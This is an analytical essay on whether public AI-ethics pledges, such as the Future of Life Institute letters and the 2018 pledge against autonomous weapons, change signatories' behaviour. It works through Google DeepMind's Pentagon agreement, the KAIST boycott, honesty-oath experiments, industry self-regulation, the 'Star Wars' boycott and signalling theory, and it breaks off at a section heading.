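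Turner is the only source for much of the story inside the company. He says he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave him their verdict. He also says he had lunch with Dean and hoped Dean would threaten to resign. Transformer's report that managers had repeatedly told staff Google would not give in comes from a single DeepMind researcher. The terms of the contract come from The Information's reporting, not from Turner.

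Turner would expect the threat to have led to at least some binding limits in the contract, so he is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never made it. This is thin evidence, because the Pentagon was demanding contracts without such limits and had just punished Anthropic for insisting on them. Pichai could have heard Dean's threat, weighed it against the government's, and signed anyway.

Dean had done more in public than most executives. He had tweeted against using AI for lethal autonomous weapons and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner says he recruited Dean for the brief.

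### Dean's departure and the resignations

On 5 August 2026 Dean announced that he was leaving Google after 27 years. He was founding a company, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues, and Google would invest in it and supply it with cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. There is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon.

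Dean stopped building Gemini when he left, and his reasons for leaving don't affect whether he kept the pledge, because it covers only what signatories do. But he stayed for about three months after Google signed, and if working on Gemini was support for autonomous weapons, he gave that support until he left. He didn't say what he thought the pledge required of him, so his departure doesn't help other signatories decide whether to leave.

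Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind on the same day. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Google said his move and Dean's were not connected. Turner's question still applies to him. In 2025 he said that he opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which suggests that he had not renounced the pledge. But he said this more than a year before the agreement, so he can't have been explaining how the agreement fit with the pledge.

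Several other employees have said publicly that they resigned over the agreement. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the deal, and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Her objections went well beyond the pledge. She opposed Google's work for both the Israeli military and the Pentagon, and had come to think that racing to deploy AI agents would do net harm.

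Her resignation is therefore evidence of strong feeling at DeepMind, but not that signing in 2018 influenced anyone. The link is clearer in an earlier case. An employee of the AI company Clarifai wrote for the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, about having signed a pledge against autonomous weapons and asked the chief executive to sign too. The chief executive told the staff that he was willing to sell such technology to the government, and the employee quit. It is still unclear which text the employee signed, because the employee dates it to 2014 and may have been thinking of the July 2015 letter, which contained no promise.

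### Silence from the other signatories

There is no well-known statement in which FLI or a prominent co-signatory called the agreement a breach of the pledge or asked DeepMind to explain it, though any signatory could fairly have asked for an explanation.

In February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) praised Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers from across the industry for defending human control over killing. Tegmark wanted lawmakers to turn those limits into law. Two days after Google signed, Axios reported that FLI's Hamza Chaudhry was pushing for more transparency. These responses were consistent with FLI's focus on governments, but they left nobody defending the pledge itself.

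Turner is especially disappointed in Russell, in whose laboratory he had worked for years. By Turner's account, Russell agreed on stage at a conference to press the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to support AI companies against government coercion, and promised a poll of its members, but neither a statement of support nor the poll appeared. Turner says that Bengio and Hinton stayed publicly silent too. These complaints concern government pressure on AI companies, not whether DeepMind kept its word, and Turner's essay gives only his side. Russell, Bengio and Hinton had all joined the boycott of KAIST eight years earlier.

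### Why KAIST answered

Walsh's private letters to Shin achieved nothing, and Turner's private proposal to Hassabis apparently didn't either. Shin answered when Walsh publicly made a demand that only Shin could meet and threatened consequences if he refused.

The letter was addressed to Shin by name, which mattered because he had the authority to speak for the whole university and everyone would know if he didn't reply. At DeepMind it was less clear who should answer. Hassabis had signed the pledge, but Pichai controlled Google's contracts and was not responsible for DeepMind's signature. The 600 employees who wrote to Pichai could ask him to change his mind, but they could not hold him to the pledge because Google had never made it.

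A research university needs visitors, joint projects and a good reputation abroad. When 56 senior researchers from 30 countries threatened to stop visiting and working with KAIST, they put all three at risk. They had little to lose themselves, since they could work with someone else. The pledge instead placed the burden on the people who kept it. Google lost nothing when DeepMind's signature came into question, while an employee who took the pledge seriously might have to give up a job. Turner's plan for Dean would have shifted some of the burden to Google, because Dean was one of the few people it would have struggled to replace.

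The boycotters had also said what would satisfy them, and Shin could meet their condition by giving an assurance. This made it easy for him to agree, but it weakened the result because the boycott ended without any evidence about the submarines. The boycotters could have asked for a list of the centre's projects, or for a visit by two outside researchers a year later. Shin might have refused, and the boycott would probably have lasted longer than five days.

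KAIST also had an easier choice than Google. Shin kept the centre, the contract and the partner, and gave up only something he said he had never planned to do. For Google, a binding ban on autonomous weapons might have meant losing the agreement and being treated like Anthropic. The same three features, a named counterpart, a penalty and an end condition, might not have been enough to make Google take that risk.

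Nobody seems to have tried a similar boycott on DeepMind. The researchers who signed the pledge could have announced that they would not collaborate with DeepMind, host its staff or speak at its events until Hassabis said publicly what "support" covered and whether the contract fell within it. Many of them would have found this harder than giving up trips to KAIST, since Google funds a good deal of AI research and hires many graduates in the field. But Hassabis could have met the condition almost as easily as Shin met his, because it did not require changing the contract.

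## Does signing a pledge change what people do?

Signing a pledge probably changes some people's behaviour a little, especially if the promise is specific and they face the relevant choice soon afterwards. Most of the evidence is about other kinds of promises, because FLI collected no information about what its signatories did before or after they signed.

### Who signs

Even if someone found that signatories of the 2018 pledge took fewer weapons jobs than other engineers, the pledge might have made no difference. People who already object to autonomous weapons are more likely to sign, a problem statisticians call selection.

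Imagine 1,000 robotics engineers who each get one offer to work on an autonomous weapon. Of the 400 who object to such weapons, 5% would take the job, compared with 30% of the 600 who don't object. Three hundred of the objectors sign the pledge, the other 100 never hear of it, and nobody else signs. Suppose also that signing has no effect on anyone.

| Group | Engineers | Take the job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
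| Objectors who signed | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Objectors who never heard of the pledge | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Engineers with no objection | 600 | 180 | 30% |

Only 5% of the signatories take the job, compared with 26% of everyone else (185 out of 700). This makes the pledge look very effective, even though it had no effect. Comparing the signatories with objectors who didn't sign would show this, but outsiders usually can't tell who objects.

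Selection also limits how much good a pledge can do, because the engineers with the most room to change didn't sign. Even if signing had halved the rate at which signatories took weapons work, it would have kept only seven or eight of the 300 out of it.

The scores Wang and colleagues gave companies for the White House commitments have the same problem. Early signers may have scored well because they were already doing what they promised. An experiment can avoid this problem if the researchers decide who makes the promise.

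### Honesty oaths

In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Nature Human Behaviour published the finished paper in 2025. Participants earned money in a sorting task and then reported their earnings. A 35% tax on the reported amount went to the Red Cross, so participants kept more if they underreported. A control group of 953 people took no oath.

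On average, people in the control group reported enough to pay 82.3% of the tax they owed, compared with 86.2% for those who took an oath. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically clear improvement. The best one raised the average to 89.7% and cut the share of people who under-reported from 31% to 19%.

The best oath was also very specific. The plain version was "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", and people who took it paid 85.0% on average. The best version replaced "in this study" with "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Swearing "upon my honor" did no better than the plain oath, and an oath about earning the trust of fellow citizens had almost no effect. But once the researchers adjusted for the number of oaths they were comparing, none was clearly better than the plain one, so the evidence for specific wording is only suggestive.

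Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, made a similar point in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*. She contrasted a promise to report one's income correctly with a general sentence such as "I hereby accept the principles of ethical conduct". The Asilomar principles are closer to the general sentence. The 2018 pledge is specific about manufacturing autonomous weapons, but not about supporting them.

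Timing is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to FLI's texts. Some participants took the oath before they earned the money and others took it just before they reported it. Those who took the plain oath early paid 82.9% on average, hardly more than people who took no oath, while those who took it just before reporting paid 87.3%. Each of these groups had only about 480 people, so the figures are rough, but the average across all the oaths was also higher when people took them later. Even the early oath came in the same session as the report, whereas an engineer who signed the pledge in 2018 might not be offered weapons work until 2026. Zickfeld and colleagues don't know how long the effect of an oath lasts.

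The stakes were also tiny, at about 24 pence of tax due per person. People who keep a promise over a few pence might still break one if keeping it meant losing their job. On the other hand, the participants were anonymous. The researchers suggest that appeals to a person's image might work better when others can see the decision, and FLI publishes its signatories' names.

Other experiments also suggest a modest effect. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested a truth-telling oath in a game where players could mislead one another. Future managers who were offered the oath to sign beforehand sent dishonest messages 41% of the time, compared with 56% for those who weren't, though the evidence for this difference was fairly weak. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average effect across a series of experiments, in one of which the oath made people less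 honest. It also notes that earlier studies, especially those outside the laboratory, had often found no effect.

### Showing programmers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that the culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code.

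All the participants then said what they would do in 11 situations, many of them adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum. The code made no statistically significant difference in any of them. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run more cleanly during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

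This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as that of the honesty oaths. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have affected their answers. And the study recorded only what participants said they would do, not what they did.

The students' answers did vary with what they knew about the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would write the software, while some of the others would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. But this could again be a selection effect, because students who remember corporate scandals may already care more about ethics.

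Nobody in the experiment signed the code, so the result applies better to people who only read the Asilomar principles than to those who endorsed them. Publishing a list of principles probably does little by itself to change engineers' decisions, but someone who has publicly signed the list has at least a reputation for consistency to protect.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

Organisations might behave differently from individuals, since they have more to gain from looking good and more people who can forget a promise. The US chemical industry is an unusually good test. In October 1989 its trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme meant to improve members' environmental and safety records and the industry's poor reputation. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

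Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and submitted the results with the chief executive's signature. They did not need an outside party to check the results. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but in its first decade it expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

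King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. About 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

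Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, so selection ran in the opposite direction from the example of the engineers. King and Lenox suggest that a dirty firm has more to gain from membership because it can hide among cleaner ones and point to the programme after an accident.

Membership did not seem to make firms cleaner. Members reduced their pollution relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, which depended mostly on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not sped up improvement.

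The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so many members could truthfully have advertised large reductions. But non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at their old pace. Perhaps campaigners turned to the firms outside the programme. Other explanations are possible, such as members reporting their emissions more carefully. The data also don't cover accidents or workers' safety.

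Responsible Care asked much more of its members than FLI asked of its signatories. Members had to report every year, met often, and could in theory be expelled. If this didn't make firms cut pollution faster, putting a name on a website is unlikely to have changed what signatories did. Violations of the 2018 pledge are easier to identify, though. A robotics company that sells an autonomous weapon has plainly broken the pledge, whereas a chemical company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices.

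Polluters' reasons for joining probably don't apply to the pledge either. A chemical company could keep polluting and remain a member in good standing, but an arms company that signed the pledge would draw attention to the products it wanted to sell. The pledge more likely attracted firms that had nothing to give up.

By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened its programme, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme, according to a government report he cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He thinks effective programmes need outside pressure on members, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. FLI's pledge has no checks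 and no forum for revising its terms.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

Companies also make promises about carbon emissions, and these are much easier to check because they usually include a number and a deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for 2020. Each target covered most of the emissions from the company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The data came from CDP, which collects companies' answers to a climate questionnaire.

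Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (9%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) still answered the questionnaire but had stopped reporting on the target before the result was known. Some had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But among the dropped targets whose results could be calculated from published emissions, 63% would have been missed.

Companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. Only three of the 88 got any press coverage for it, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. The researchers found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage, or environmental ratings, though the companies' ratings and the tone of their coverage had improved when they announced the targets.

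Honesty may even have hurt companies' share prices. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx, two of the three companies in the news, did about 6% and 4% worse than expected around the time of the reports. Two companies' results are weak evidence, but other firms could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to say nothing. Google DeepMind has so far also chosen to say nothing about how its pledge fits with Google's Pentagon agreement.

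The 61% success rate does not show that the targets worked, because Jiang and colleagues did not test whether setting a target reduced emissions. The companies chose to set targets, decided how demanding to make them, and reported their own results. Some would have cut their emissions just as much without a target, because they were closing old plants or their electricity supplier was switching to cleaner fuel.

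These results are more useful for predicting what happens when a company wants to abandon a promise. The companies had set percentage targets with deadlines and were sent a questionnaire every year, yet nearly a third of the targets disappeared. The 2018 pledge would be easier to abandon because it has no deadline by which anyone would expect an answer.

### Refusing "Star Wars" money

The closest precedent for the 2018 pledge is a boycott by American scientists in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile defence system that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The proposal became a large research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures from university scientists who refused to take SDI money.

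Signatories of the pledge against Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funding "pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds, and encourage others to join us", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS). The 2018 signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" autonomous weapons, and also invited others to join. Both groups made promises about their own conduct and hoped to influence the government by doing so.

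The SDI pledge is much easier to interpret. A physicist knows whether she has applied to a particular Pentagon office for a grant, and she doesn't have to decide what "support" means. It covers only one programme, so it ends when the programme does. That also makes it narrower, since a signatory could have taken money from another part of the Pentagon for nearly identical work.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers counted signatures by department, and the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed. This probably gave the promise some informal enforcement, because a professor who took SDI money after most of the department had refused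 it would have had to face those colleagues every day. FLI's signatories, by contrast, are scattered around the world and mostly don't know one another.

Selection was probably strong here too. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, the sort of work a university physicist might do. Some signatories may therefore have refused money for research they didn't object to in itself, in which case their promise did more than restate their opinions. The poll covered a broader group than the professors who signed, so this is only a possibility.

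Scientists who signed the pledge could also have lost military grants for other work. Physics Today quoted Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, as saying he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who outspokenly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Organisers at Princeton warned in 1985 that some signatories might suffer personally, according to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*.

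The campaign doesn't seem to have left SDI short of researchers. Its office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research early in 1986 and had enough money for only a tenth of them, its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. James Ionson, the office's chief scientist, said most of the signatories worked in irrelevant fields. Both men had an obvious interest in playing down the boycott, but Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student speaking for the campaign, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work. Because the office had ten proposals for every one it could fund, thousands of scientists could have kept their promise without stopping any projects.

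John Kogut, an Illinois physicist and one of the organisers, thought the campaign had worked in another way, writing in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that it had convinced many members of Congress that SDI was a bad idea. He was hardly a neutral judge, and the pledge's influence is hard to separate from that of other scientists who were lobbying Congress against SDI at the same time. The signature counts also don't show how many people turned down money they would otherwise have taken.

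In a parallel campaign, staff at government and industrial laboratories signed a letter urging Congress to limit SDI. The organisers did not ask them for a pledge. These staff had little control over who funded their work, and Physics Today noted that for some, pledging to refuse SDI money might have amounted to promising to resign. Many of the engineers who signed FLI's pledge in 2018 were in much the same position, but FLI asked them to make the same promise as professors who could choose their own projects.

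## What did a signature tell other people?

A signature can be informative even if it doesn't change the signatory's behavior. Readers could learn a fair amount about what AI researchers believed from FLI's lists of signatories, because most researchers had little reason to misreport their views. The lists were much less informative about whether a company would turn down weapons work, since a company that planned to accept such work could sign just as easily.

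### When only the sincere sign

Suppose two robotics firms are thinking about signing the 2018 pledge. One means to keep it, and the other means to build autonomous weapons if a good contract comes along. Both would gain if people believed them, perhaps because idealistic engineers would want to work there. Only the sincere firm will sign if

cost to the sincere firm < gain from being believed < cost to the insincere firm

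If the gain is larger than both costs, both firms sign, and nobody can tell them apart.

Suppose each firm gains $100,000 from signing and spends $20,000 on legal advice and business lost from nervous customers. The insincere firm would also lose $400,000 if someone caught it breaking its word. A 10% chance of being caught adds an expected cost of $40,000, which brings its total to $60,000, still less than the gain. It would decline to sign only if the chance were above 20%. FLI did not monitor signatories, which reduced the chance of being caught, especially for secret military work.

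Readers can still learn something from a signature if only some of the insincere firms sign. If 100 of 200 firms are sincere, and all of them sign along with 25 of the others, 80% of the signatories are sincere, compared with 50% of all the firms.

### What people can learn from free talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, isn't bound by it, and nobody can check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show why such statements can still be informative. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally is able, the easy job would bore her, and if she isn't, the demanding one would be too stressful. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can take her word for it. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, she will say she is able even if she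 isn't, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

Most researchers who signed the 2015 letter were closer to the first situation, because someone who thought AI safety research was pointless would have gained little by persuading colleagues to do it.

People often want to exaggerate a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker can still communicate, but only roughly, by indicating which of several ranges the truth falls in. Suppose researchers' worry about AI is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each wants to seem 10 points more worried than they are. If FLI had asked for a number, they would have inflated it, and readers would have stopped trusting the numbers.

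Researchers can only sign a letter or not sign it. Suppose their levels of worry about AI are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each wants to seem 10 points more worried than they are. If everyone above 30 signs, readers will assume that signatories are at 65 on average and everyone else is at 15. A researcher at 20 wants to seem to be at 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she doesn't sign. A researcher at 40 wants to seem to be at 50, which is closer to 65, so he does. Readers can therefore learn something from the list of signatories even though everyone wants to exaggerate. But if everyone wanted to seem 30 points more worried, even the least worried would sign, and readers would learn nothing from a signature.

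The 2018 pledge is harder to believe than an opinion because it concerns what the signatories will do. Farrell and Rabin suggest asking whether the speaker would want people to believe the statement only if it were true, and whether the speaker would want to carry it out once believed. A drone company's promise could fail both tests. If the company secretly planned to build autonomous weapons, it would still want its rivals to believe the promise and stay out of the market, and their absence would make breaking the promise more profitable. The promise passes both tests if the company's owners would hate to build such weapons whatever their rivals did, but readers can't tell that from the list of signatories. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

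### Four kinds of cost

A signatory can make a statement more credible by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, to back it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted such losses into four kinds, by when the signaller incurs them and whether they depend on what the signaller does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, applied the four kinds to AI.

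"Tied hands" are consequences that people face only if they break their word. The 2018 pledge relied almost entirely on these, since a signatory who built an autonomous weapon would face embarrassment and perhaps lose staff. The Asilomar principles created only weak consequences of this kind, and the 2015 letter almost none, because neither contains a promise.

"Sunk costs" are the money or effort that people spend at the start and can't get back. Filling in FLI's form takes a minute or so. The researchers who travelled to Asilomar and argued over drafts spent more time and effort than those who later signed online, but the list of signatories doesn't separate the two groups.

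"Installment costs" arise after signing, whether or not the signatory keeps the promise. None of FLI's three texts imposed any, though requiring a yearly report would have done so. A later pledge by Boston Dynamics and other robot makers comes closer. They promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots and to review their customers' planned uses "when possible". These reviews take staff time for as long as the companies sell robots.

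Signatories pay "reducible costs" at the start but can recover them by keeping their word. FLI could have asked each company for a deposit and returned it after ten years without a violation. This would have been awkward to run, because someone would have had to decide whether each company had complied.

Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online to test how credible each kind of cost makes a threat. They read that one country had threatened another with war over some territory, and that the threat carried no cost, a low cost or a high cost. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

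| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

People found a low-cost threat no more credible than a free one, except when the costs were reducible. The pledge tied most signatories' hands only slightly, so it may have been about as convincing as a plain statement of intent. But even the free threats scored above the middle of the scale, so a plain statement may convince quite a few people. The experiment also involved threats between imaginary countries, and it measured what people believed, not whether they were right.

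Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the same four kinds of cost to ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that an aggressive state may gain more from being trusted than a restrained one, and would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would. Two other difficulties they discuss apply to the pledge. The rewards for breaking a commitment can grow, so a company that turned down a small weapons contract in 2018 to protect its reputation might accept a much larger one in 2026. Intentions can also change, as Google's did when it dropped its rule against weapons, so a signature from 2018 is evidence of what a company's leaders wanted at that time.

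### A robotics firm with military customers

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, had more to lose than most signatories. It promised not to make "killer robots" in August 2014, four years before FLI's pledge, when it had 56 employees, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its clients included several militaries and major military contractors (The New Atlantis, 2015). Its co-founder Gariepy wrote in an open letter that the company "has more to lose than others might". Clearpath's website said it was putting ethics ahead of "potential future revenue" (Hennessey, 2014, *Here's the World's First Robotics Company to Pledge*).

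HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies* agreed that the promise would affect Clearpath's business in the short term. But Communitech's *So you want to build a billion-dollar company* called the promise "certainly effective" as publicity for a small company. Clearpath also kept its other military business, so the promise may have cost the company little overall, or even made it money.

Still, a firm that secretly hoped to sell autonomous weapons would probably not have made this promise. Its military customers would have read the announcement and taken those contracts elsewhere, while Clearpath lost only work it didn't want. The promise therefore fits the inequality fairly well. But Clearpath was already committed by 2018, so it gave up almost nothing more by signing FLI's pledge, and people learned little from its signature.

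AI researchers mostly risked little by signing, partly because they could easily find other jobs. Belfield argues that the shortage of AI specialists gave them a lot of bargaining power, and quotes Demis Hassabis's advice that they "vote with their feet". The low risk makes their signatures weaker evidence of commitment, but their bargaining power gave employers a reason to read the lists. A Google manager who found dozens of the company's engineers on the 2018 pledge could learn who might refuse a weapons project, and would have struggled to replace them.

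### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published the 2015 letter, Musk announced that he was giving FLI $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommends. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them (Siegel 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The letter probably didn't persuade him, since he had attended the Puerto Rico conference and was an early signatory.

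Only Musk paid for the large donation attached to the letter, so it is evidence that he was sincere but not that the other signatories were. Even for Musk the evidence is modest, because he was very rich and the donation brought him a good deal of attention.

But researchers didn't need to know his motives to find the donation useful. A computer scientist could learn from the letter that respected colleagues approved of safety research, and from the donation that somebody would pay her to do it.

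FLI planned to spend about $6 million in the first round, spread evenly over three years. Nearly 300 applicants sent proposals, and FLI funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, thought there were more good proposals than FLI could afford, and added $1,186,000. The funded projects included work on AI systems that learn what people want by watching them and systems that explain their decisions. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* also lists $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

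Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. It thought some of the projects would have been funded elsewhere. It noted that some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

Applying for a grant took more effort than signing the letter, but the applicants also wanted money. The prospect of a grant could even have tempted some researchers to sign, though not the first 70 or so, who signed before Musk's announcement. FLI also said that anybody could apply and the best ideas would win, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*.

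FLI asked more of the researchers it funded than of the people who signed. Every grantee had to report their progress every year.

### Why people signed, and what others heard

People who signed the same text often had different reasons. In interviews that the Future of Life Institute published with the Asilomar principles, Yoshua Bengio defended the principle on shared prosperity because he thought people were more likely to misuse AI in an unequal society. Stefano Ermon of Stanford didn't want his research to help anyone start wars or build deadlier weapons. The principle on capability caution bothered Dan Weld, but Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville liked it because he thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for it.

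The most detailed evidence about signatories' motives comes from FLI's 2023 pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and AI in South Africa, said that people sign a document like this if they agree with it on average.

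The signers were mostly trying to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others hoped the public would take the risks more seriously.

The 37 who replied may not be typical, and the pause letter was more controversial than the 2015 letter, so its signatories may have had more to disagree with. But the replies fit the theory of cheap talk well. A reader could correctly have inferred from Vardi's signature that he was worried about AI, but not that he wanted everything in the pause letter.

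This rough message was enough for other researchers in 2015. A PhD student wondering whether her professors would laugh at her for working on AI safety could see Bengio's and Hinton's names, and knew her professors could too, without needing to know which sentences the two agreed with.

The public received a more garbled message, especially after Musk's donation. Engadget's headline was *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet*, a reference to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and The Christian Science Monitor's was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned that Musk was afraid of robots, but not that AI researchers wanted more work on reliability.

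Governments were the main audience for the weapons letters. Gariepy also signed the founders' letter of 2017 and said that the UN discussions "must be addressed now" (Clearpath Robotics, 2017). Diplomats had heard this from campaigners for years. It was probably more persuasive coming from people who ran robotics companies and might have made money from the weapons, although many of the founders had no military customers to lose.

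### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspect that some companies publish ethical principles to win trust and hold off regulation, a practice they call "ethics washing". Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of guidelines, including the Asilomar principles. He argued that guidelines from the AI industry give legislators the impression that companies and scientists can govern themselves, so specific laws aren't needed. When companies do ask for laws, he added, their requests tend to be vague, and he gave Google as an example.

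Insincere companies can sign a pledge as easily as sincere ones, but doing so works only if legislators believe them. A legislator who knows that signing requires nothing of a company and that nobody checks should learn very little from a company's name on a list.

The charge partly applies to the Asilomar principles. The 23 principles include no call for legislation, and a company could endorse all of them without changing a product. But Hagendorff mainly criticizes guidelines that companies write for themselves, and FLI drew up this list with academics and industry researchers. He also wrote that none of the 21 guidelines discussed existential threats, but the Asilomar principles do.

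The 2015 letter doesn't ask for regulation either. Open Philanthropy even hoped the grants and similar work would make "counterproductive regulation" less likely. It was worried about bad rules, not rules in general, and as a philanthropic funder it had no AI products to sell, although a critic could quote its hope as evidence for the charge.

The charge of trying to keep legislators away fits the weapons texts much less well, because their signatories asked for regulation. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, which were among the companies with the most to lose from AI regulation, also didn't sign the pledge as companies.

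A company could still ask for a ban on weapons it never planned to sell and then, when legislators turned to privacy or liability, use the trust it had earned. Nobody could detect this from FLI's lists without also checking what the company's lobbyists asked for.

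## Did the statements build lasting norms?

The weapons letters and the 2018 pledge probably strengthened a norm against letting machines decide to kill people, but other campaigners had started that norm, and the largest military powers have not accepted it. Legislators' staff have cited the Asilomar principles for years, but it is hard to find a decision the principles changed.

### How a norm takes hold

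*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, the norm emerges as people with strong views about how others should behave try to persuade them. For example, Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to treat captured medical staff as neutral, not as spoils of war.

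If the advocates convince enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly. More governments then join, partly because others have and they want to look respectable. In the last stage, following the norm becomes a habit and hardly anyone argues about it, as with women's right to vote today. Many norms never reach the tipping point.

Women's suffrage took a long time to become an established norm. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but by 1930 only twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted women's suffrage before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, while some later adopters acted without any such pressure.

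Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have accepted them. It also matters which states these are. Britain and France both made landmines, so their decision in 1997 to support a ban could help it far more than support from a country that had never made them.

The theory is mainly about states, but Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to spread in a similar way within a country, and mention research on how gentlemen in the American South stopped duelling. FLI and Walsh were advocates in this sense. They tried to persuade AI researchers and governments at the same time, and might have succeeded with one group and failed with the other.

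### What would count as evidence

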